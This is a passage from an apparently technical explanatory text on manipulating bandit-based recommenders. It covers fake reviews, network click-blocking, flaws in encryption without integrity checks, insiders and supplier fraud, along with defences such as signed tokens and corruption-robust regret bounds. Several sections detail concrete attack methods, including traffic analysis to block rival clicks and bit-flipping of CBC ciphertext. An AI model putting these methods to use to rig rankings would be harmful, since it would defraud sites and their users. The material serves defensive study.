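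The recruited reviewers are real people with genuine accounts who buy the product, so checking that each account belongs to a different person would not expose them. Under the definitions used in this field, they are neither fake accounts nor infected users, but the seller decides their ratings.

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022) found that buying reviews was associated with a significant but short-lived rise in a product's average rating and number of reviews. The study also used a sharp, temporary change in Amazon's policy to test whether manipulating ratings causes sales to change, and concluded that the effect is large. Part of that effect must come from shoppers who read the reviews. The study did not measure how much came from changes in Amazon's recommendations, and it is not evidence that a bandit algorithm was involved.

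Dilution could explain why the rise is short-lived, since genuine ratings keep arriving after the campaign ends. Amazon's removal of fake reviews could also explain it.

Zeng and colleagues see a resemblance between their two-thirds result and the habits of these sellers, who praise their own products and do not run down others. The resemblance is loose, because the result applies to nearly worthless targets, while *The Market for Fake Reviews* found that sellers also bought fake reviews for products with many reviews and high average ratings. In the model, the best attack on behalf of such products uses almost every fake record against rivals. Sellers may prefer praise for a simpler reason. Where a review requires a purchase, running down a rival means buying its product, and the review hurts only one of many competitors.

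The limited supply of willing reviewers restricts the trade in fake reviews and makes it easier to detect. In Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews*, one of the researchers explains that sellers have to buy fake reviews from a relatively small number of people. The same reviewers turn up on many unrelated products, and the researchers could identify the buyers with high accuracy from this clustering alone. An attacker who reused a limited set of fake accounts across many items would leave a similar pattern. This method would probably miss an attacker who promoted only one restaurant, because the restaurant would share no reviewers with other sellers.

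## What authentication and cryptography can prevent

An attacker with fake accounts uses the site as any visitor would. To alter other people's clicks or contexts, she needs a position between those people and the site, and Garcelon and colleagues doubt that she can usually get one. Their argument has four premises:

1. A man in the middle must read and change the messages that pass between users and the site.
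2. Authentication and encryption generally protect those messages.
3. Nobody on the network can read or change messages that have this protection.
4. The protection does not stop malware on a user's own device.

They conclude that man-in-the-middle attacks are hardly feasible in practice, and turn to the attacker who controls one user's device.

The argument holds for an outsider who tries to change a click on its way to the server. It does not cover an attacker who blocks messages she cannot read, or one who has access to the data after it is decrypted. It also does not show that infected devices are the main remaining threat, since fake accounts require no break-in.

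### What a protected connection guarantees

An early standard for managing network equipment, reprinted in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Security Services*, defines three security properties that a recommender needs. Data integrity means that nobody has altered or destroyed the data without authority. Data origin authentication means there is evidence for the data's claimed origin. Confidentiality means that unauthorized people cannot see the data. A recommender also needs freshness, which means that a message is recent and the receiver has not accepted it before.

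On the restaurant site, integrity stops an attacker from turning a click into a non-click. Origin authentication stops her from crediting a click to somebody else's account, and freshness stops her from having one click counted fifty times. Confidentiality makes it harder for her to find the clicks worth attacking.

Websites protect their connections with TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) sets out the current standard, a minor revision published in July 2026. The browser and the server first agree on secret keys for the connection. The server then sends a certificate, which ties its name to a public key, and signs the whole exchange with the matching private key. A man-in-the-middle attacker can copy the certificate but cannot sign her own exchange with the server's private key. Both sides then encrypt their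 data so that the receiver can detect any change. These guarantees should hold even if the attacker controls the entire network.

An outsider cannot read or rewrite clicks if the site and the browser use TLS correctly. But the TLS standard lets developers decide how their programs interpret certificates, and a phone app that accepted any certificate would let a man-in-the-middle attacker do both.

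TLS always authenticates the server, but authenticating the client is optional, and most sites identify their users through a login inside the connection instead. MSN's published example of a click report contained only a reward and an event key. TLS would protect such a report from changes in transit, but an attacker could open her own secure connection and send an invented report. The site would count it if she knew or guessed a valid event key and the site checked nothing else.

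TLS rejects repeated messages within an ordinary connection, but its optional 0-RTT mode lets a returning browser send data in its first message, before the server has replied. An attacker can record that message and send it again, so a site that accepts clicks in this mode needs its own check for duplicates.

The protection covers the click only between the browser and the machine that decrypts the connection. That machine often belongs to a content delivery company rather than the site. The click still has to pass through the service that joins it to the logged decision, and then through the log, before it reaches the learner.

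### Signed impression tokens

A site can close the gap in click reports by tying each one to an impression, which is a single showing of an item to a visitor. Suppose the site puts café A at the top of the page for account 481 at noon. Along with the page, it sends a token with these fields:

account 481 | café A | context record 7730 | 12:00 | random number | tag

The tag is a message authentication code, a short checksum that only the site can compute because only the site has the secret key. When the visitor clicks, the browser returns the token. The server recomputes the tag and compares the account in the token with the one logged in. It also checks that the token has not expired and that it has not received the random number before.

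An attacker who invents a token has to guess its tag, and her chance of guessing a 128-bit tag is about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸. If she replays a genuine token, the server recognises its random number as already used. If she changes café A to restaurant E in the token to credit A's click to E, the tag no longer matches. The same happens if she changes the account or the context.

A long random event key gives much the same protection as a token if the server looks up the decision in its own log, checks the account and accepts each key only once. Tokens are useful when the server that receives the clicks does not have ready access to the log.

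Tokens also restrict fake accounts, because each account can respond only to an item that the site has just shown it, as with MSN's event keys. An attacker who wanted to keep the popular new restaurant hidden could no longer send hundreds of zeros whenever she chose. She would have to wait for the site to show the restaurant to her accounts, while genuine visitors kept adding likes.

A token proves that an account had one opportunity to respond to a particular item and has used it once. It also proves which item the site chose and which context the site received, but an infected browser can still display a different item, and the context may be false. The token does not contain the reward, because the site issues the token before the visitor responds.

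### Encryption without integrity

TLS combines secrecy with a check for changes, but some forms of encryption provide only secrecy. The Paillier scheme is a clear example. Multiplying two of its encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum:

E(a) × E(b) = E(a + b)

In *Secure Outsourcing of Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ciucanu, Lafourcade and colleagues use this property to run UCB on rented cloud computers. At the end, one computer adds up the arms' encrypted rewards without being able to read them, and only the client can decrypt the total. An attacker who had the public key, but not the private one, could use the same property to change the result. If she multiplied the encrypted total by E(100), the client would decrypt a total that was 100 too high.

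The protocol encrypts its other messages with AES, a standard cipher, in CBC mode, which does not detect altered messages either. Each message to an arm's computer begins with a bit that determines whether the algorithm pulls that arm. In CBC, a random block travels with the message, and flipping a bit in that block flips the matching bit in the first block of the decrypted text. An attacker on the cloud's internal network could therefore, in principle, reverse the instruction without knowing any key. The proofs do not cover this attack because they assume that the computers do their work correctly and that an observer only reads the traffic.

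*Encrypted Linear Contextual Bandit* (Garcelon, Perchet and Pirotta, 2021) describes an algorithm that lets the server learn entirely from data it cannot read. The user's device encrypts the context and the reward with homomorphic encryption, which allows the server to add and multiply the encrypted numbers. After too many multiplications, however, the result can no longer be decrypted correctly.

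A rule like LinUCB also needs to invert a matrix, take a square root for the exploration bonus and find the highest index. The algorithm, HELBA, approximates each of these with additions and multiplications alone. To invert a matrix V, it picks a number c at least as large as the sum of V's diagonal, starts from X = I/c and M = V/c, and repeats

new X = X(2I − M), new M = (2I − M)M

until X is close enough to the inverse. If V is just the number 4 and c is 5, X goes from 0.2 to 0.24 to 0.2496, approaching 1/4. The server finally sends an encrypted choice to the user's device, which decrypts it and shows the item.

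HELBA's regret grows like √T, ignoring logarithms, as it does for the unencrypted algorithm, but HELBA needs much more computing time. On a toy problem with two arms and two features, 130 rounds took 20 hours and 39 minutes, or more than nine minutes per recommendation. At that speed, the restaurant site's million visits would take about 18 years. Better hardware and software would shorten this a great deal, but the method was far too slow to serve live visitors.

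The encryption in Garcelon, Perchet and Pirotta's scheme does not stop a user from submitting false data, so they claim too much when they write that they introduce it to avoid tampering with data as well as to protect privacy. The scheme distributes its public key widely, and anyone who has the key can encrypt a false reward that the server cannot tell from a true one. Their security analysis assumes that users and the server are "honest-but-curious", meaning that they follow the protocol but try to learn each other's data. A dishonest user could lie about her context and her reward. She could also misreport the result of a comparison that the server asks users to decrypt when it decides whether to update its estimates.

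When ratings are encrypted so that the server cannot read them, the server also cannot reject one that is out of range, such as −225, as an ordinary site can. A zero-knowledge range proof, which shows that a hidden number lies within limits without revealing it, could restore this check. It would require more computing, and it could not show that a diner's rating was honest.

HELBA still helps against white-box manipulation, which depends on knowing the algorithm's estimates, because it encrypts those estimates and an employee with access to the server cannot read them. This protection requires careful handling of the keys. In the basic version, a trusted third party gives all users the same secret key, so malware on a single device could steal it. Garcelon, Perchet and Pirotta describe an extension in which users have their own keys and the third party helps convert their data.

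More recent research on secure bandits continues to address secrecy. *Secure Best Arm Identification in the Presence of a Copycat* (2025), for example, concerns a setting where an observer watches the learner's choices to find out which arm is best.

### An infected device with valid keys

False data from an infected device can pass every check described so far. Malware in the browser can change a click before TLS encrypts it. The site issues impression tokens to the infected browser as it would to any other, so a click made by the malware carries a valid token for the right account, item and time.

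Storing the account's key in a secure chip prevents malware from copying the key to another machine, but malware on the same machine can usually still request signatures from the chip. A site could require a fingerprint for each signature, as many banking apps do for payments, but few people would put up with that for clicks on restaurants.

Cryptography can still limit what the malware does. If a cookie holds the user's browsing history, the site can add a message authentication code to stop malware from inventing a history. The malware can still restore an old copy of the cookie unless the site keeps track of the latest version. The code would obstruct the attack on one user's context, but it wouldn't prevent an attacker with click control from building up a false history by browsing.

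Tokens limit the malware to one response per impression, and the site can cap the number of clicks it counts from an account each day. If the cap is 20 and the attacker controls 100 devices, she can add 2,000 false clicks a day, so the 10,000 in the earlier restaurant example would take her five days. To check whether clicks are genuine, the site needs evidence from outside the device, such as payment records for a sample of rewards.

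### Blocking a click without reading it

A network attacker, such as someone who runs a café's Wi-Fi or works for an internet provider, may be able to block clicks even if she cannot forge them. If the site records a reward of 0 whenever no report arrives in time, as the design of Microsoft's Decision Service allows, it wrongly records each blocked click as a non-click. Even a failed attempt to alter a click can have this effect, because TLS ends a connection when it detects an error.

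To use this against a rival listing, she has to infer from encrypted traffic which site the visitor is using, which listing it showed and which message reports the click. The IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, uses the term traffic analysis for extracting such information from the size and timing of messages. Its *Network-Based Website Fingerprinting* (2020) describes research that identified individual social media users on encrypted connections from the amount of data alone. Similar methods can recognise Netflix videos.

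The site's name used to be the easiest thing for an eavesdropper to learn, because browsers sent it unencrypted at the start of a connection. In March 2026, the RFC Editor's *RFC 9849 on TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (2026) announced a standard for encrypting that first message. The server's internet address and message sizes remain visible. A page that shows a café with a large photograph may be recognisable from its size alone, and a short message a few seconds later may well be the click.

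The attack can succeed even if the attacker blocks some of the wrong clicks. Suppose the owner of the second-best listing, with a click rate of 9%, wants to overtake the best one, with 10%. On the networks she controls, she blocks 90% of the best listing's clicks and mistakenly blocks 10% of her own. She succeeds if those networks carry more than about 12% of the site's visits. A large internet provider might carry that much, but a café's Wi-Fi would carry far less.

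An attacker who cannot tell the listings apart gains much less. If she blocks half of all clicks, a 10% click rate falls to 5% and a 1% click rate falls to 0.5%, so the listings stay in the same order. But if the site uses location as context, it will wrongly learn that people on her network rarely click on anything.

The attacker can block click reports more easily if the site sends them over their own connection to a separate address, because the page keeps working when she blocks that connection. If the reports share a connection with the page, she cannot remove one from the encrypted stream unnoticed and has to cut the whole connection. The visitor is then likely to notice and reload.

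A site can also treat an impression with no report as missing data and leave it out of the average instead of recording a 0. It then needs a report for every impression, including those without a click. Otherwise every report would be a click, and every listing would have a click rate of 100%.

Suppose the best listing draws 100 clicks in 1,000 showings, and the attacker blocks half of all reports about it without knowing which ones contain clicks. If the system counts each missing report as no click, the recorded click rate falls to about 5%. If it leaves those showings out instead, the rate stays at about 10% but is based on half as many records.

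This works only if she cannot distinguish clicks from non-clicks. If she can, she blocks 90 of the 100 clicks and lets the 900 non-clicks through, which leaves a click rate of 1.1%, hardly better than the 1% under the old rule. She can also raise her own listing's recorded rate from 1% to about 9% by blocking nine tenths of its non-clicks. This attack was impossible under the old rule, which counted missing feedback as 0, so blocking could only lower a listing's average.

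All reports therefore have to look alike, with the same length and the same delay after the page loads. TLS does not hide the length of messages, but Rescorla notes that the endpoints can pad them. A click usually opens the listing's page too, and the attacker may see that traffic. The site can count the request for that page as the click. To block that request, the attacker would have to stop the visitor from opening the page, and the visitor would probably try again.

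Recording missing reports separately from non-clicks also shows the site how uncertain its click rates are. If 1,000 showings produce 45 clicks, 455 non-clicks and 500 missing reports, the true click rate could lie anywhere between 4.5% and 54.5%. An unusual number of missing reports for one listing, or from one network, is a reason to investigate. For sites that already have data on each arm, Garcelon and colleagues suggest comparing the average reward in new records with the average in old ones. This could also reveal clicks that disappear without a trace, though a restaurant's popularity can change without an attack.

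### Vouching for devices and people

Device attestation, anonymous rate-limited tokens and proofs of personhood help a site decide whether an account should influence what others see, and each certifies something different. TLS and impression tokens do not help with that decision.

Device attestation gives the site a signed statement about the phone or app that sent a report. Google offers it to Android apps as Play Integrity, and Apple offers App Attest on its own devices. Roughly, the statement certifies that the app is genuine and that the device passed the company's checks. This makes it harder to run thousands of simulated phones on one server.

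The statement does not certify that a person is using the phone. A rack of genuine phones can pass, as can an ordinary phone whose owner has let a malicious app tap the screen. A backdoor that enters the firmware before the manufacturer signs it may also pass, because the device is running the software the manufacturer approved. Websites have fewer options than apps. Google proposed a comparable check for browsers in 2023 and dropped it the same year, after critics objected that sites could use it to block browsers they had not approved.

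Privacy Pass provides anonymous tokens. A service that already knows something about the user, such as that they have a genuine phone or an account in good standing, vouches for them to an issuer. The issuer signs a token without seeing its final form, and the user's device later presents it to a website. The website can tell that a service vouched for the visitor, but neither the website nor the issuer can tell from the token which user it belongs to. Each token works only once and the issuer can limit how many it gives each user, so the scheme can also limit how often one device acts.

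Apple's devices have supported a version of Privacy Pass since 2022, and the IETF published its core as standards in 2024. Designs that enforce a separate limit for each website were still drafts at the end of 2025, so a site in 2026 cannot assume that most visitors have tokens that enforce such a limit.

The limit raises the cost of an attack in proportion to the number of devices needed. At ten tokens per device per day, the 82,000 fake clicks in the warm-start example would take 820 devices ten days. The operators of Fuyao, whose malware Bitsight found on about 38,000 apparent devices, could do it in a few hours if all those devices qualified for tokens. People can also sell tokens they do not need. Because tokens are anonymous, a site that accepts them in place of accounts cannot check whether many unrelated products share the same reviewers.

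A proof of personhood certifies that its holder is a real person who has not already registered with the same scheme. The scheme may rely on government documents, meetings in person or biometrics. The best-known biometric project, World, scans people's irises. In 2024, regulators in Spain and Hong Kong ordered it to stop collecting these scans. European Union law requires member states to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, and these might eventually provide a less controversial basis for proofs of personhood. For now, a restaurant site that required any such proof would probably deter many more genuine visitors than attackers.

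Even a perfect scheme would not guarantee honest ratings, since the reviewers whom Amazon sellers recruit would pass its checks. An attacker could also pay people to lend her their proofs. At $5 each, 10,000 accounts would cost her $50,000, whereas without the requirement they might cost almost nothing. Malware can also act in the name of users whose devices it infects, and those users already have whatever proof the site requires.

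### Insiders and data suppliers

Once the server has decrypted a click, TLS no longer protects it from the site's staff, its contractors or an intruder with their access. Any of these insiders might change a reward in the log, or use the token key to sign impressions that never happened. Garcelon and colleagues' point about protected channels does not apply to insiders, who can alter everybody's data.

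A site can make its logs harder to tamper with by signing each complete record, including the reward, as soon as the click arrives. Each record also contains a hash of the previous one, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in that record changes. The learner checks the signatures and hashes before training. An attacker who can write to the log but does not have the key then cannot add or alter records unnoticed, which prevents direct poisoning of a warm-start log. An insider who controls the machine that signs the records can still enter false ones, so the site should keep that machine separate from the people who run the learner and store the key in dedicated hardware.

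A trusted execution environment offers further protection against administrators. It is a sealed region of a processor where a program can work on unencrypted data that the rest of the computer cannot read. Garcelon, Perchet and Pirotta suggest it as a faster alternative to homomorphic encryption. The hardware can also certify which program it ran, but not whether the records fed to that program were true.

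Suppliers cause a similar problem when a recommender depends on data from other companies. In *SAMBA*, Ciucanu, Lafourcade and colleagues (2022) describe a parent company whose website recommends items from several local stores. Each store is one arm and keeps its own data. For each recommendation, the stores send encrypted scores to a server, which masks and shuffles them so that a second server can pick the highest without learning which store sent it. The protocol makes the same choices as the ordinary algorithm. With 100 arms and 100,000 rounds, most of the algorithms they tested took about 15 minutes, or 9 milliseconds per round, so this kind of secrecy takes far less computing time than HELBA's.

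The weakest store could cheat by claiming the highest possible reward whenever the algorithm chose it. The algorithm would come to prefer that store, and the secrecy would hide the fraud, because the servers cannot read the rewards and the parent company sees only the total. Ciucanu and colleagues acknowledge that the stores may be competitors who need an incentive to take part honestly, and assume that a payment from the parent company's budget provides one. But if the payment rose each time the algorithm chose a store, it would encourage the store to exaggerate its rewards. The protocol assumes that no participant tampers with data, and does not address selfish suppliers.

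If several suppliers reported on the same arm, the learner could compare their reports. Ciucanu and colleagues mention work by Mitra, Hassani and Pappas that does this to withstand false data. *Federated Multi-Armed Bandits Under Byzantine Attacks* (2022) also deals with participants who may send anything. In SAMBA, each store is the only source for its own arm, so there are no other reports on that arm to compare.

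Signatures establish who supplied what. A developer who downloads a reward model can check its hash against the one the publisher gives to detect any later changes to the file. This check does not help if the publisher tampered with the weights. Similarly, a signed restaurant description shows which owner wrote it, so the site can hold that owner accountable if it is false.

### Which control affects which attacker

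The table shows what each control does on its own if the software works correctly. "Costlier" means that the attacker needs more devices, accounts, time or knowledge. The insider has access to the site's servers, while the log poisoner can write to stored records but has no keys.

| Control | Network outsider altering messages | Network outsider blocking clicks | Insider | Infected device | Fake account | Log poisoner |
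|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS | Prevented | Costlier | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Signed impression tokens | Costlier | Unaffected | Costlier | Costlier | Costlier | Costlier |
| Identical reports, with silence as missing data | Unaffected | Costlier | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Homomorphic encryption | Unaffected | Unaffected | Costlier | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
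| Signed and chained log | Unaffected | Unaffected | Costlier | Unaffected | Unaffected | Prevented |
| Device attestation | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Costlier | Costlier | Unaffected |
| Anonymous rate-limited tokens | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Costlier | Costlier | Unaffected |
| Proof of personhood | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Costlier | Unaffected |

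## Regret guarantees when the total corruption is limited

Most of a site's controls make false feedback harder to produce but don't stop it, so some will reach the learner. The learner can still guarantee low regret if the total amount of false feedback is limited. The usual limit is the corruption budget C, the largest total change to the rewards that a guarantee allows for. If C = 1,000, the guarantee holds against any attacker who flips at most 1,000 clicks, regardless of which clicks she flips or when.

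### Whose regret counts

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced this budget. One of its examples is restaurant recommendation. Most diners' feedback follows a steady pattern, but competitors add fake reviews, and building work next door can make a restaurant temporarily less pleasant without any malice. Another example is a bot that repeatedly triggers an advertisement without clicking on it, to make a competing advertisement look better.

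They computed regret from the altered rewards, so a false click counts as reward. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, computed it from the true rewards instead. They argue that the operator of a site troubled by click fraud or fake reviewers wants to serve genuine visitors well, so only uncorrupted rounds should count.

Regret of order C is unavoidable on the true rewards, even for a learner that knows C, but regret on the altered rewards can stay low. Suppose one item always earns 1 and another always earns 0, and in each of the first 2C rounds an attacker swaps the two rewards with probability 1/2. The two items' records then look alike, so any learner loses about C in true reward because it can't tell which item is better. An adversarial bandit algorithm such as Exp3 still has low regret on the altered rewards, because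 what it gains by choosing the worse item in swapped rounds offsets what it loses by choosing that item in the others.

A bad recommendation harms the site only if a person sees it. Rounds from fake accounts therefore cause no harm, and neither do rounds in which malware browses while the infected user is asleep. An infected user who is at the screen is a real visitor, so regret in those rounds counts as harm. A bound on regret over all rounds includes rounds with and without a person, and it overstates the harm by at most the regret in the rounds without one.

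### From a product to a sum

Lykouris and colleagues started from active arm elimination, an algorithm that shows all arms in turn and permanently drops an arm once its average reward falls clearly below another's. An attacker who falsifies on the order of log T early rewards can make it drop the best arm. They fix this by running several copies of the algorithm in parallel and choosing at random which copy acts in each round. A copy that acts in one round out of a hundred receives only about a hundredth of the false rewards. It learns slowly but reliably, and when it drops an arm, the faster copies drop it too. This works because the attacker must decide how to change the reward before the random draw.

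The resulting bound is the ordinary regret bound multiplied by K × C. For the restaurant site, the ordinary bound is the sum of 1/gap over the nine weaker listings, which is about 283 if we ignore constants and logarithms. With K = 10 listings, a budget of just C = 100 raises the bound to 283,000, over three times the 90,000 clicks that the site could lose at worst.

Gupta and colleagues replaced the product in the regret bound with a sum, about KC + 283, or roughly 1,300 for the same budget. Their algorithm, BARBAR, works in epochs and never drops an arm. How often it shows each arm is inversely proportional to the square of the arm's estimated gap from the best, so a listing that looks poor still gets a few showings. It estimates those gaps from the previous epoch only, so the influence of a false reward fades.

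The factor K remains because an attacker can lengthen an epoch. If she records zeros for the best arm throughout one epoch, all arms look equal, and the next epoch becomes about K times as long, with the system showing every arm equally often. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) presents a successor, BARBAT, which fixes the length of each epoch in advance so that false rewards cannot extend it.

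The constants left out of these bounds can determine whether a method is useful. If a 10% chance of failure is accepted, BARBAR's first epoch on the restaurant site would last about 99,000 visits, its second 396,000, and its third would continue past the millionth visit. The true gaps are too small to affect its choices during these epochs, so it would show all ten listings equally often and lose the same 45,000 clicks as choosing at random.

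### Which attackers are strong and which are weak

Both of these algorithms assume a weak adversary, who commits to her change before the algorithm draws an arm. In *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) show that the difference between weak and strong adversaries can also be expressed as two ways of measuring the same attack. Suppose every attacker plans, before the draw, how she will change each arm's reward if that arm is drawn. The strong measure defines the round's corruption as the change to the arm that is drawn, while the weak measure defines it as the largest change in the plan.

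Suppose an insider plans to erase every click on the best listing, which lowers its average reward by 0.1. If the learner shows that listing 10,000 times in a million visits, the total change is about 1,000 under the strong measure. Under the weak measure it is 100,000, because the planned change counts in every visit, even when the listing isn't shown.

Most attackers on the restaurant site are strong adversaries by timing. An insider or a man in the middle edits a click report after seeing which listing it concerns. Someone who blocks clicks on a network infers the listing from the traffic before blocking. Malware with click control and the owner of a fake account both see the page before they respond. A weak adversary would be a bot programmed in advance to click whatever is at the top of the page between noon and one o'clock.

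The timing matters less, however, for infected devices and fake accounts, because each can falsify only the rewards of its own visits, and a visit begins before the site chooses a listing. Ten thousand such visits therefore change the rewards by at most 10,000 under either measure, so a guarantee stated in the weak measure covers them too. The insider can falsify rewards in any round, which is why her two totals differ by a factor of a hundred.

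### Limiting the pull of any one record

Dropping arms one by one requires showing the same arms repeatedly. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) explains that this is impossible when the available items and their features change between visits, as they do in most recommenders. A linear learner with d features therefore needs another defence.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, found one by changing how much each record counts. In ridge regression, a record has more influence when its context is unfamiliar. LinUCB already measures unfamiliarity with the term behind its exploration bonus, u = √(xᵀA⁻¹x). A false reward attached to a context with a large u can swing the estimated weights a long way, so an attacker gets the most from such records. The new algorithm gives each record

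weight = min(1, τ/u)

where τ is a threshold that the operator sets. The weight times u can never exceed τ, so a false reward that is off by 1 adds at most τ to the error, measured on the scale that the exploration bonus uses. All false rewards together add at most τC. With τ = √d/C, that total is √d, about the same as the error that ordinary noise causes anyway, and roughly doubling the exploration bonus covers both.

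For d = 10 and C = 1,000, τ is about 0.003. A record with u = 0.1 then has about 3% of its normal weight, and one with u = 0.01 has about 32%. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2022), which extends the method to nonlinear models, points out that the algorithm favours uncertain items when it chooses what to recommend but gives uncertain records less weight when it estimates.

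The discount slows learning, because the algorithm needs more records before it knows an unfamiliar kind of item well. This adds regret of order dC, so that the total, ignoring constants and logarithms, is

d√T + dC

Earlier methods for changing contexts had simply enlarged the bonus to allow for C, and their corruption term was dC√T.

No algorithm can improve on this bound by more than logarithmic factors. Even without an attacker, some problems force regret of order d√T. The dC term arises when, for example, d items share no features and an attacker makes the best one look ordinary whenever it appears. She uses her budget only when the site shows that item, so the learner has to show it about C times before her budget runs out. The learner cannot identify the hidden item, so it has to show each of the d items about C times, which adds regret of order dC.

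Under the weak measure, the attacker's budget also runs down in rounds when the item does not appear. Liu and colleagues prove a bound of d√T + √d × C for that measure, which again matches the known lower bound. The learner must choose arms at random to achieve this bound, because an attacker who can predict the next arm can plan a change to that arm alone, which makes the two measures equal. LinUCB and the weighted algorithm of He and colleagues are both predictable, so neither can benefit. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues draws arms from a distribution that stays fixed during each phase, then drops the arms that trail by more than noise and corruption could explain. It must be given C. It also requires the same list of arms throughout, so it would not suit a site whose contexts change with every visitor.

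### What the bounds mean for a million visits

The table applies both formulas to d = 10 and T = 1,000,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Total change to rewards, C | Strong measure, d√T + dC | Weak measure, d√T + √d × C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 11,000 | 10,300 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 13,200 |
| 10,000 | 110,000 | 41,600 |
| 100,000 | 1,010,000 | 326,000 |

Under the strong measure, corruption adds as much to the regret bound as ordinary learning does at C = 1,000, when an attacker has altered one reward in a thousand. At C = 100,000 the bound is uninformative, because the total loss over a million rewards between 0 and 1 cannot exceed a million.

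On the restaurant site, the guarantee becomes vacuous at a much smaller C, because even showing everybody the weakest listing loses only 90,000 clicks. The strong bound reaches 90,000 at C = 8,000, and from C = 3,500 it exceeds the 45,000 clicks lost by choosing listings at random.

Infected users who make up 1% of visits can falsify 10,000 rewards, which makes the strong bound useless for this site. The weak measure gives 41,600, which is hardly better than choosing at random. A corruption budget assumes the false rewards could occur on any visit, whereas guarantees based on user identity use the fact that they come from particular accounts.

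If the best item always leads by a clear margin, the first term of the regret bound shrinks. He et al. show that when every other item trails the best by at least Δ, regret is of order d²/Δ + dC. With d = 10 and a margin of 5 percentage points, the first term is 2,000, while the dC term is unchanged.

### Why tolerance has to be bought with exploration

A guarantee can hold despite 1,000 altered rewards even though attacks on LinUCB need total corruption that grows only as the square of log T. Both can be true because, by the forged-regret argument, the better an algorithm performs without an attacker, the less corruption an attacker needs to take control of it.

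He et al. turn this into a limit on every algorithm. If an algorithm's expected regret is at most R on every problem without corruption, then an attacker with a budget C of order R/d can make the algorithm's expected regret grow in proportion to T on at least one problem.

An example with ten listings shows where R/d comes from. Suppose 10% of visitors click on café A when they see it, 5% click on each of the other nine, and the algorithm loses at most 1,000 clicks on this problem in a million visits. Showing any of the other nine instead of café A loses 0.05 clicks on average, so the algorithm shows them at most 20,000 times in total. At least one of them, say restaurant E, therefore appears no more than about 2,200 times.

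Now suppose that E really draws clicks from 15% of visitors, and an attacker erases two thirds of those clicks. The records look the same as before, so the algorithm again shows E about 2,200 times. By erasing around 220 clicks, the attacker makes the site lose nearly 50,000, because the algorithm shows café A to almost everybody else. An algorithm that showed E more often would have forced the attacker to erase more clicks, but it would also have lost more clicks in the first case, when E really was worse.

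With the weighted algorithm, the operator makes this trade by choosing a tolerance for corruption in advance and setting τ to match. If the true corruption stays below the tolerance, regret is of order d√T + d × tolerance, whether or not anybody attacks. If corruption exceeds the tolerance, there is no guarantee. A tolerance of √T, here 1,000, at most doubles the bound, so the bound's order stays the same. A tolerance of 10,000 raises the bound to 110,000, even in a year with no false clicks.

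### When nobody knows C

An operator rarely knows how much of her data is false, but she can set the tolerance to √T and obtain regret of order d√T for any C up to 1,000. The limit on all algorithms shows that she cannot tolerate much more corruption from a strong adversary without accepting higher regret on some problem with no corruption. With R = 10,000, the danger point R/d is 1,000, which is also where her guarantee ends. To tolerate ten times as much corruption, she would have to accept regret of order 100,000 on some problem with no corruption, whatever algorithm she used.

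Under the weak measure, not knowing C increases regret much less. He et al. note that their algorithm, combined with Wei et al.'s method for adapting to an unknown budget, has regret of order d√T + dC for any C under that measure. This does not contradict the limit, because the attacker who hid restaurant E had a large C under the weak measure. She erased only 220 clicks, but her plan lowered the restaurant's average reward by 0.1 in every round, for a total of 100,000. The bound guarantees nothing at that level, so her success does not violate it.

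Regret guarantees also depend on whether the attacker's budget limits the corruption in every run or only the average across runs. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) makes this distinction for bandits with K arms and no contexts. An attacker who does nothing in 99 runs out of 100 and alters 100,000 rewards in the other has an average total of 1,000, but a guarantee for C = 1,000 would fail in the run that was attacked.

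Rangi and colleagues also prove that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, capturing UCB takes an average total change of at least order log T. This is because UCB eventually shows every arm at least log(T/2) times, whatever the records contain. The bound rules out Zuo's attack, which needs a smaller total change, for such rewards. The difference is slight for a real site, since log(T/2) is only about 13 for a million visits.

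### When the true rewards also change

The linear bounds under the strong measure assume that the true weights stay fixed. But tastes change with the season or the news, so a cautious operator might want a guarantee that holds for any sequence of true rewards, even when some feedback is false. Liu and colleagues gave the first such bounds for linear bandits. Against a strong adversary, the first term of their regret bound is √(d³T), or about 31,600 for ten features and a million rounds, compared with 10,000 when the weights are fixed.

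*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, October 2026) closed this gap, achieving regret of d√T + dC if the learner knows C. Regret is again defined by the true rewards.

Rarely shown items caused the difficulty. Algorithms designed for rewards that change over time usually divide each reward by the probability of choosing that item, as MSN's Decision Service did. A strong adversary can wait until an item with a probability of 1% is shown and then forge its reward, so that a change of 1 shifts the estimate by 100. A weak adversary's change affects that item's estimate in only about one round out of a hundred, which cancels the hundredfold increase on average.

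Di and Gu's algorithm avoids dividing by the probability. It gives each item a radius, a number that can only grow over time and that limits how far a single reward can shift the estimates. The algorithm also adjusts its choice probabilities to offset the remaining error. It requires a fixed list of items with fixed features. It has to approximate a continuous range of items with a list whose length grows exponentially with d, so Di and Gu leave open whether a fast algorithm can achieve the same rate in that case.

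### Altered contexts

None of these budgets covers an attacker who alters contexts. The weighted algorithm calculates each record's weight from the recorded context, which such an attacker falsifies.

*Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack, 2022) shows that a learner that knows the total corruption C can obtain regret of order d(C + 1)√T by running LinUCB with a larger exploration bonus. The bound holds for both false rewards and false contexts. Each item has its own feature vector in every round, and the paper measures the corruption of contexts in a round as the sum, over all items, of the distance between the true and altered vectors.

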